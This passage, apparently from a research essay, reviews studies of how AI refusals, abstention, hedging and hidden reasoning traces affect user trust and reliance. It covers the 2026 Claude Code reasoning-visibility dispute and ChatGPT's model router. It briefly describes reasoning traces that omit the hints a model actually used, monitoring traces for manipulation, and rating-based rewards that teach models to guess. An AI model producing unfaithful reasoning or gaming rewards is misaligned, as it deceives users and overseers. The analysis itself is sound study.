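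In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011. Both effects are very small, perhaps because many people overlooked the label or didn't understand it. Of the participants asked, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines.

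The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp instead and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. Stamping three-quarters of the false headlines cut willingness to share the stamped ones from 29.8% to 16.1%. Willingness rose to 36.2% for the unstamped false headlines and from 40.9% to 44.5% for true headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. In that group, the implied truth effect disappeared, as the model predicts, and even reversed slightly.

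Much of the extra confidence was justified, although Pennycook and colleagues present it as an unwanted side effect of warnings. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines each person saw were true. The harm came from the other four, which people also became more willing to share.

A chatbot's refusal only partly resembles these warnings, because the chatbot is judging itself, while a fact-checker judges other people's headlines. The user may conclude that the chatbot is careful, or that it doesn't know very much.

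### Answers from a chatbot that sometimes refuses

Nahar and colleagues tested which conclusion people draw. Their 599 American participants each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and geography, and responses that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. The team had prompted the models to write both a correct and a false answer to every question, and told participants only at the end that some answers were deliberately false.

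One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In each refusal, the system said it was unable to answer the question. One of the groups that saw two refusals and one of the groups that saw four were also given a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

Participants rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5. Their ratings were about the same whether or not the system refused some questions, and no matter how often it did. They took refusals as a sign of low confidence, but didn't think a system that refused was more confident in the answers it gave. These results count against the prediction. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people read a refusal as doubt about one question, and don't infer that the system has a stricter standard for answering the others.

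However, this doesn't show that users miss a clue they ought to notice, because the refusals didn't make the remaining answers more accurate. The team chose which questions the system would refuse, and exactly half of the answers in every group were false, so a participant who trusted the remaining answers more would have been mistaken. Participants could partly see the errors, since they rated false answers about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, and they had little reason to think the system was careful. People might react differently to a system whose refusals did leave it with better answers.

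The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment had almost nine times as many participants, and the increase in belief it found would be less than 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

Refusals had a much clearer effect on satisfaction, and people liked them even less than false answers. The table shows the average satisfaction with the refusals, also on a scale from 1 to 5.

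| | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals | 1.24 | 1.41 |

With four refusals, the increase from giving a reason was not statistically significant. Participants who got four refusals with reasons saw each of the two stock reasons twice, and a reason may sound more like an excuse when repeated. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from impatience with a system that keeps failing to answer.

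Even with reasons, two refusals lowered average satisfaction over the whole session from 3.38 to 3.21. This is almost exactly what one would expect if people disliked the two refusals and felt the same about everything else:

(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) ÷ 18 = 3.22

The dislike didn't extend to the system as a whole either. Afterwards, participants rated the system on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and whether they would use it again, and the average did not differ significantly among the five groups. People who rated the system highly on one item tended to rate it highly on all of them, so the team combined the items into a single score and has no separate result for trust.

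The team also measured need for cognitive closure, or how strongly a person wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. People with a high need for closure did not find individual refusals especially unsatisfying, but they rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that sometimes did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. The users who most prefer a system that always answers are therefore somewhat less likely to notice when it is wrong, which is a good reason not to make a system guess more often to please them.

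Nahar and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They collected ratings but did not observe whether anyone acted on an answer. Because the questions came in random order, they couldn't test whether a refusal changes how people judge the next answer. Both reasons given for refusing concerned a lack of good information, not a rule or a safety concern. Policy refusals would be more important to test, because greater trust in the other answers would usually be a mistake in that case.

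### Whether people follow the next piece of advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to an AI's advice after it had abstained. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each time, they made a choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their mind. One group got advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions from the third to the sixth. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

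| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to follow later advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing, though that drop could easily be chance. About three-quarters of the participants were in this less confident group, so the two changes nearly cancel out, and a study that reported only the average would have found no effect on reliance.

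The gap between the two groups of experts is partly due to a decline among those who always got advice. When their first choice was poor, these experts followed the advice 57% of the time at first and 41% later. Among experts whose AI had abstained, the rate rose from 61% to 67%.

The implied truth effect doesn't seem to explain this, because abstention did not raise the experts' confidence in the AI's advice significantly more than it raised other people's. The instructions did give participants a reason to take the advice more seriously, since they said the AI would give advice when its input was likely to be beneficial. In fact, the researchers picked the abstentions at random.

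The researchers' explanation is that people who think they know a subject have to keep weighing the AI's advice against their own judgement, and an occasional abstention gives them a rest. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained did report less mental burden, at 2.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of about 15, so most of the difference is still unexplained.

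One possibility is that experts grew tired of being contradicted. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other was advised to pick a different good option, even if they had already chosen well. However, experts who met more disagreement were no less likely to follow later advice. With only 115 experts in the whole experiment, that comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

The AI's advice was always good, so following it could improve a decision or replace one good option with another, but could not make the decision worse. Experts made better final choices when the AI had sometimes abstained, but if some of the advice had been bad, they might have followed more of that too. The experiment is good evidence that abstention can change reliance, and much weaker evidence that it improves calibration.

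### What people do with the gap

In selective prediction, an AI system shows its output when that output is likely to be right and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. Researchers usually evaluate such systems by assuming that people handle these remaining cases as they would without AI, but experiments show that this assumption is often wrong.

In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether phrases written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Software suggested the right label for every clear phrase. For ambiguous phrases, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", it suggested the right label to one group and the wrong label to another, and abstained for a third group. People labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when the suggestion was right, 42% when it was wrong and 69% when the software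 abstained.

These figures give a rough rule for when a system should abstain. If a share q of its suggestions on ambiguous phrases is right, showing them beats abstaining when:

76q + 42(1 − q) > 69

This requires q to be above 79%, which is high for phrases that people themselves find hard to classify. The calculation assumes that people would respond to each suggestion the same way if right and wrong ones were mixed.

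Abstaining did not lower the software's ratings. All three groups rated its performance, competence and trustworthiness similarly, which fits Nahar and colleagues' finding about overall ratings. But this included the group that got wrong suggestions, so the participants evidently couldn't tell how good the suggestions were. About half of the people in the two groups that always got suggestions said the suggestions hadn't influenced them. Many of those who said this in the group with wrong suggestions must have been mistaken, which is a good reason to measure reliance instead of asking people about it.

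An earlier experiment found that telling people only that an AI has abstained can make their own judgments more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. An AI system had been too uncertain to classify any of these photographs alone, and the researchers varied what they told participants about each one. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they got no message and 61.9% when they were told that the AI had deferred to them. The researchers think the message led people to expect a difficult picture and look harder.

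Showing people the AI's uncertain prediction made them less accurate on average. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 5.1 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the AI on the pictures it got right, so correct predictions could improve their accuracy less than wrong ones could reduce it.

Clinicians seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion when an AI withheld predictions about hospital patients with severe breathing problems. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians decide on treatment for three possible causes (pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease), which a patient could have in any combination. The AI gave a separate prediction for each cause, and in one group it replaced its wrong predictions and a few right ones with the message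 "the model defers to you". The table covers only the predictions that the system marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of cases without the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of cases with the disease | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions got rid of the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, even though all of them had first had to confirm that they understood it didn't mean that. Their other explanation is that the diseases the AI did mention came to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. In that case, withholding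 some predictions would lead clinicians to give more weight to the rest, which is close to the implied truth effect.

The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work and 2 points among those who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what an abstention means. But the experienced clinicians were also more often physicians and tended to be older, and the team did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

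### Hedges and general warnings

Instead of refusing, a system can give an answer and mark it as uncertain. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, described by Nahar and colleagues, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a language model and less reliant on it. Hedging helps users decide which answers to check if it appears mainly on those that are likely to be wrong, but not if it appears on every answer.

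General warnings have the same weakness. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested different messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The messages lowered people's trust in the models' competence and good faith, and made them less willing to follow the models' advice. But people felt no better able to judge when to rely on a model. A user who becomes equally wary of every answer will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

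Lower trust doesn't always mean lower reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in a model's answer about academic papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance did not change significantly, possibly because several were short of time and edited little of what the model gave them. The study may also have been too small to detect a real change.

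### How user ratings can teach a model to guess

Companies commonly train chatbots by having people compare or rate responses, then rewarding the model for producing the kind of response they liked. Nahar and colleagues point out that if people prefer a false answer to an honest refusal, this method will reward guessing.

Their own figures show how strong the incentive could be. Participants who saw no refusals gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.38. Half of their answers were correct and half false, and people rated the correct ones about 0.75 points higher, which puts correct answers at about 3.8 and false ones at about 3.0. The best-liked refusals scored 1.9. Suppose a company used these ratings directly as rewards. A model with a probability p of being right would expect to earn this much by guessing:

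3.8p + 3.0(1 − p)

Even with no chance of being right, the model would earn 3.0 by guessing and at most 1.9 by refusing, so it would learn never to refuse.

The incentive to guess changes only if a false answer scores below a refusal. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a false answer −3. If p is the probability that a guess is correct, guessing raises the expected score when p − 3(1 − p) is above zero, or when p is above 75%. The threshold is the same for the user at the start of this section, who lost three times as much from a wrong answer as she gained from a right one. A reward that reflects how much mistakes harm users will teach a model to abstain when users would want it to.

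Nahar and colleagues didn't train a model, and their participants rated one response at a time. People may behave differently when they choose between two. The Chatbot Arena votes that Pasch analysed are closer to real training data. In those votes, refusals that cited a lack of information or ability won only 13% of comparisons with ordinary answers. Nobody checked whether the ordinary answers were true, so some votes probably went to confident guesses.

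Benchmarks can create the same incentive. Nahar and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues, who argue that tests that score only accuracy reward guessing. If a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI's published rules rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, the opposite of how these participants ranked them. A company that wants its model to follow OpenAI's ranking can't rely on user satisfaction alone. It could have raters check the facts before they choose between responses, or penalise false answers to questions whose answers it knows.

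Ratings might be less misleading if people gave them after discovering which answers were false. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated each answer immediately and lost nothing by believing a false one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how experience with false answers had affected their trust in language models. About 31% described a significant loss of trust and 20% a minor one, but 49% said their trust had not changed. Some said they trusted a model more for everyday questions than for important ones, so people whose trust had not changed were not necessarily careless. Still, the result suggests that even delayed ratings would penalize false answers too little.

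Preference training doesn't discourage every kind of refusal. Several of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested ranked a bare refusal first when the prompt revealed a malicious motive. Training could therefore produce a model that often refuses because of a rule but rarely because it doesn't know the answer.

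## What happens to trust and reliance when the reasoning is hidden?

When a company hides a model's reasoning trace, how much users lose depends on how they would have used it. A programmer who reads the trace to find mistakes loses a way to catch them, while someone who would have skimmed it and come away impressed may judge the answer better without it.

### Does visible reasoning make people agree with the AI?

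In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then used new candidates' education and experience scores to predict whether each would get the job. They made a first guess, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

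After 20 candidates, participants also began to see a score for personality fit, which influenced the outcome more than either of the other scores. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this score. They designed the task so that the AI would be the better judge in the first half and the participants would be in the second.

One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", so they knew the model was reasoning but could not see the reasoning. A second group saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs.

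| | Reasoning hidden | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the first half to the second | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied on the AI less when they had information it lacked, but people who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less than those who didn't. One paragraph of reasoning was about as persuasive as three, so shortening the reasoning would not have solved this problem.

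People who saw extensive reasoning gained 3.2 points less accuracy from extra knowledge than people who saw none. Part of this gap arose because people who saw reasoning were modestly more accurate in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was usually wise. The reasoning must therefore have reduced their second-half accuracy by less than 3.2 points.

Agreement measures reliance, although Chen and colleagues describe the higher agreement as higher trust, and their survey questions about trust came before the task. The reasoning was also tidier than a real trace. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model rewrite the original as three reasons supporting the final decision, which would remove most doubts and false starts. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the summaries companies now show than to raw traces.

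Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested both. They gave high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. The other four each saw one addition, which was either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

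The last column of the table is the difference between the first two. It would be zero for someone who accepted answers at random.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
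| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' table, people who saw the full trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the full trace. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

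The groups were small. Overall, participants judged 60.4% of answers correctly with the full trace and 53.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study provides weak evidence that traces help and no evidence that hiding them protects people from wrong answers.

Traces seemed to help when participants didn't already know the answer. On problems they said they couldn't solve, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% without it. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, they judged 61.7% correctly with the trace and 47.4% without it. But on the few problems where they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with the trace and 80.0% without it. Visible reasoning was also least useful to Chen and colleagues' hiring managers when they had knowledge of their own. In both studies, the reasoning may have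 distracted people from what they knew.

Participants found only 56.5% of the full traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. But an unhelpful trace may be a useful warning. When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% and were correct 55.8% of the time. With summaries they found unhelpful, they were correct 58.3% of the time, possibly because a summary can leave out the confusion that would have made a reader suspicious.

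### What readers notice in the reasoning

Readers can check a trace only if they notice its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's moral judgement of an illustrated situation, along with its reasoning. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

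| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust closely followed agreement, with a correlation of 0.82. The literature review in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) similarly reports that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with a model's output, and less on the quality of its reasoning. Still, trust dropped by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail.

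Confident wording such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but hardly changed their trust or agreement. A company that edits its models' reasoning to sound more confident could therefore make mistakes harder to spot with little change in its trust ratings.

Everyone in this experiment saw some reasoning, so it can't show the effect of hiding reasoning. But it does suggest a risk in summaries, because they leave things out by design and a missing step was the flaw readers noticed least.

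People may prefer a reasoning format that is less useful to them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning in several formats, with errors planted in some of it. Participants preferred reasoning organised into a plan or a series of smaller problems, but found errors more easily in plain step-by-step traces. With their preferred formats, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. A company that chose the most popular format could therefore make errors harder to find.

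Hiding the reasoning, then, seems to reduce reliance a little. This improves calibration when the user knows something the model doesn't, and may worsen it when the user has no other basis for judging the answer. None of these results shows how people feel about a company that hides its model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues' participants saw a spinner, and nothing suggested that anyone had decided to withhold the reasoning.

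More information doesn't always raise trust either; trust dropped in the *PaperTrail* study. The researchers suggest that participants may have become warier of the model while trusting the interface around it. Hiding reasoning may also reduce users' sense of control. *Watching AI Think* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who could inspect and edit a model's reasoning felt more in control and more aware of its assumptions.

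### Why companies hide the trace

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning trace and showed users a summary instead. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, mentioned user experience and competition, and also made a safety argument. OpenAI wanted to monitor the trace for signs that a model was manipulating users. It thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make the trace presentable, and it didn't want to show users a trace without that training. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its full traces visible in January 2025, OpenAI made its own summaries more detailed.

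In May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning that developers could read from Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its site for testing models, with summaries. Developers complained on Google's forum that they now had to guess why a prompt had failed. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied that the change was cosmetic and didn't affect how well the model worked, and that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. Kilpatrick also accepted that some developers needed the raw text, and said Google could look into bringing it back to AI Studio.

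Anthropic gave much the same answer a year later. Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the tool hides reasoning because "most people don't look at it". Hiding it also shortens the wait for users, because the company doesn't have to produce a summary. But speed is a weaker reason to withhold the raw text, which doesn't need a second model to write it, and one developer in the discussion asked for the raw text for this reason. Anthropic's documentation also says that summaries prevent misuse, and several commenters assumed that the main motive was to stop competitors from copying the model.

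Other commenters thought the company might be hiding traces because they are unreliable. They cited Anthropic's own research, which tested whether models' traces mentioned the hints the models had been given and used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. One person asked why a company would worry about rivals copying something so inaccurate. Another answered that reasoning improves a model's performance even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

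These reasons support different policies. If few people look at the reasoning, a company can hide it by default and let those who want it turn it on. To prevent copying, the company has to withhold the raw text from everyone, including the developers who have the best use for it.

### Claude Code from February to April 2026

Claude Code reads, writes and runs code on a developer's machine, often for long stretches without supervision. In early 2026, Anthropic made several changes to how it reasons and, at about the same time, stopped displaying the reasoning. The table combines Anthropic's account with the dates on which reasoning disappeared from one developer's logs.

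| Date | Change | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | The model decides how long to reason about each step | Usually works better than a fixed budget |
| 4 March | Default effort drops from high to medium | The wrong trade-off; reversed on 7 April |
| 5–12 March | Claude Code stops displaying reasoning | Affects only the display |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly discards earlier reasoning in some sessions | Made Claude forgetful and repetitive; fixed on 10 April |
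| 16 April | A new instruction limits the length of replies | Hurt coding quality; reversed on 20 April |

In early April, a user complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the user as Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD and noted that Claude had written the attached report. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the full report, which covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions.

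The report linked the disappearance of Claude's reasoning to worse work. Claude read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The developer also interrupted Claude more often, with interruptions rising from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 actions.

The report also estimated how much Claude was reasoning after the text disappeared, using the length of the encrypted signature that still came with each hidden block of reasoning. In 7,146 earlier blocks with visible text, the length of the signature and the length of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.97.

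| Period | Estimated typical length of a block of reasoning |
|---|---|
| 30 January – 8 February | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 characters |
| 1–5 March | 560 characters |
| From 12 March, all reasoning hidden | 600 characters |

These figures weaken the report's main claim. Reasoning had become much shorter before Claude Code began to hide it, and it didn't shrink further once it was hidden. The number of files read per edit had also dropped to 2.8 by the third week of February. Hiding the reasoning made a decline harder to see, but the data give little reason to think it caused one.

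The developer's workload had also grown, from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in March. Some of the extra mistakes may have come from harder or less closely supervised tasks. That could not explain the whole decline, since much of it came before the workload grew.

Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change", affecting only what users saw. He suggested that Claude, when it analysed the logs, might have taken the missing text as a sign that less reasoning had occurred. This was a fair objection to linking the decline with the disappearance of the text, but it didn't explain the estimates from the signatures. To address those, Cherny pointed to the two other changes, which let the model set its own reasoning length and lowered the default effort. He advised users who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting.

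According to the blog post *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Laurenzo replied that her team already used the maximum setting, and Cherny later conceded that the model did no reasoning on some steps. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Microsoft research manager Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who also found Claude "extremely sloppy" at maximum effort. The lower default couldn't have affected Laurenzo's team or Papailiopoulos.

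On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed the lower default effort, the bug and the limit on length. As Cherny had said, the change in the display was not one of the faults, but users had been right that something was wrong. The oldest fault dated from 4 March, so none of the three can explain why the AMD logs had begun to show less reasoning in February. The new way of deciding how long to reason, which Anthropic did not count as a fault, is a more plausible cause.

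### Several causes, one blank space

Suppose a developer saw Claude edit a file without reading it first. With the reasoning hidden, the developer couldn't tell from this behavior what caused it. The table shows what the developer would probably have learned from a visible reasoning trace, or just from a count of the tokens (small units of text) spent on reasoning.

| Possible cause | Visible trace | Token count |
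|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | Shorter reasoning | Lower |
| No reasoning on this step | Nothing | Zero |
| Bug discarding earlier reasoning | Reasoning that overlooks earlier decisions | Perhaps unchanged |
| Change in the display only | Reasoning of the usual length | Unchanged |

Anthropic now offers the kind of count requested in the AMD report. Its *Extended thinking* says developers can see how many of the tokens they pay for were internal reasoning. A count doesn't reveal any reasoning for rivals to copy, and it would have settled much of the argument over whether Claude was thinking less. It would have been less useful for finding the bug, which changed what earlier reasoning Claude retained.

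Even Anthropic's engineers, with far better access than any user, took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. They were running two unrelated experiments, one of which changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They also found it hard to distinguish early complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback.

Users came up with their own explanations, much as social media users do when they suspect a shadowban. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported speculation that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to cut costs or to free computing power for its next model. Others thought that nothing had changed and that users noticed Claude's flaws more because they had got used to it. Anthropic denied that it had reduced the default to save computing power, and said in its postmortem that it never intentionally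 degrades its models. But users couldn't check this, and a shortage of computing power was easy to believe because the company had announced few large data centre deals and had suffered several outages.

The company had announced some of the changes, but their effects could still surprise users. Cherny pointed to a message in Claude Code that explained the lower effort setting and let users reject it. One developer on Hacker News still noticed the change only when the quality of the work "nosedived", and lost about a day fixing it. Anthropic found that most users kept the medium setting even after it added more notices.

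The postmortem did not restore everyone's trust. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who had cancelled their subscriptions and others who felt "gaslit" because the company had at first suggested that nothing was wrong. One user thanked Anthropic for the explanation but doubted that the company had fixed everything. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that publishing the postmortem was constructive, but that it came about seven weeks after the first fault. In a Hacker News thread under another post by bcherny, one person accused the company of closing complaints while quietly fixing the problem, and another was glad that the team was responding and investigating.

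It is hard to say how much of this anger was about hidden reasoning, because users were also angry about bad code, slow answers from the company and usage limits they reached early. People who complain online are not typical customers, and no survey compared trust before and after the reasoning disappeared. The clearest effect of hiding the reasoning was that Anthropic's denials, including the true ones, became impossible to verify.

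The drop in reliance is easier to judge. The AMD report describes going from many simultaneous sessions back to supervising one at a time. Claude's work really had become worse, so relying on it less was good calibration. The developer made this adjustment without the reasoning trace, by watching what Claude did to the files.

### What the major products show now

Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw traces. For developers who build on Anthropic's newer models, even the summary is now optional. The main exception is DeepSeek R1, which shows its raw traces.

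| Product | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Full trace |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | Summary |
| Google's Gemini | Summary |
| Claude models up to Opus 4.6, for developers | Summary by default when reasoning is on |
| Claude 5 and later models, for developers | Nothing by default; summary on request |
| Claude Code, as of April 2026 | Nothing by default; summary on request |

Anthropic has a different model write the summaries, so a developer who reads one is two steps away from the process that produced the answer. The company charges for all the reasoning, including the parts it doesn't show. It is also testing short progress updates that developers see between a model's actions, while the reasoning stays hidden.

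Developers can easily think they have saved a model's reasoning when they have not. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports looking for Claude's reasoning in saved sessions and finding just a 600-character signature that only Anthropic can decrypt. According to the documentation McCanna read, getting the full text required an enterprise agreement. A business that kept those logs to record why an AI acted as it did would not have the explanation.

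### Who would benefit from seeing it?

Developers have the strongest case for seeing the reasoning. In the Hacker News discussion, one said he stopped Claude and redirected it when its reasoning was heading in the wrong direction. More often, he read the reasoning after Claude had failed, to understand what had gone wrong before trying again. Another often realised from the reasoning that she had left something out of her instructions. A third used software to monitor the reasoning for signs of a shortcut and interrupt the model.

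Not all the developers agreed. One had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing anyway, in which case interrupting it would only waste time. Another thought that reviewing the code was a better way to find out what it did. But developers only need a trace to suggest what to check, even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's inner workings. They can then run the code to see whether their suspicion was right.

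Someone who asks about a medical symptom or a legal dispute usually has no such test. The hiring experiment suggests that visible reasoning could lead this person to disregard something she knows and the model doesn't, such as how her symptoms have changed. But if she knows nothing about the subject, Palod and colleagues' results suggest that she may judge an answer even less well without the reasoning. Neither experiment supports hiding reasoning from the public to protect them. The participants were also new to the task and had only a few cents at stake, and people may read more carefully when the answer concerns their own health.

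Showing these users arguments for and against an answer looks more promising than showing them a reasoning trace or no reasoning at all. In Palod and colleagues' study, such arguments led people to accept fewer wrong answers than any other format did, and more right answers than the answer alone did. A company could offer these arguments without revealing the trace, because a model can write them after it answers. The group that saw them had only 25 people, so the idea needs a larger test.

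Developers would still need the reasoning itself, or at least a summary and a token count. Offering these as a setting would suit both groups fairly well. Most people keep the default, as Anthropic found with its effort setting, and those who look for the reasoning are likely to know how to use it. But a setting that offers only a summary can't help them if the problem is in what the summary leaves out.

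## Is it better to withhold silently or to tell the user?

Hiding a model's reasoning, as Claude Code did, does not change the answer. A company can also change the answer, by sending the request to another model or by making the same model less capable, and must then decide whether to tell the user. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried saying little or nothing, and both had to explain themselves to angry users.

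### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved some ChatGPT messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could send individual messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

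This was halfway between silent and visible withholding. Users could find out which model had answered, but they had to suspect a switch first, and they would have had to ask again after every message. OpenAI had originally presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". According to the technology news site The Decoder, one user's tests found that the router also redirected harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about ChatGPT's own persona.

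In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield describes the anger of people who were paying to choose their model and found another one answering. One complained of "silent overrides" and said the menu for choosing a model was now only for show. Users also could not turn off the router that switched models. A notice would have dealt with the secrecy, but users who wanted to choose for themselves would still have been annoyed.

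Many users were also attached to GPT-4o, an older model, and had already complained that GPT-5 seemed cold, so some of the anger was about losing a model they liked. The router may not have withheld anything of value, since a more careful model may give a better answer to someone in distress. People resented the arrangement, but we can't tell from this episode how much of their resentment came from the missing notice.

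### Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic said in its launch post that three kinds of request would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8: those about cybersecurity, those about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. The company promised to tell users whenever this happened, and said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

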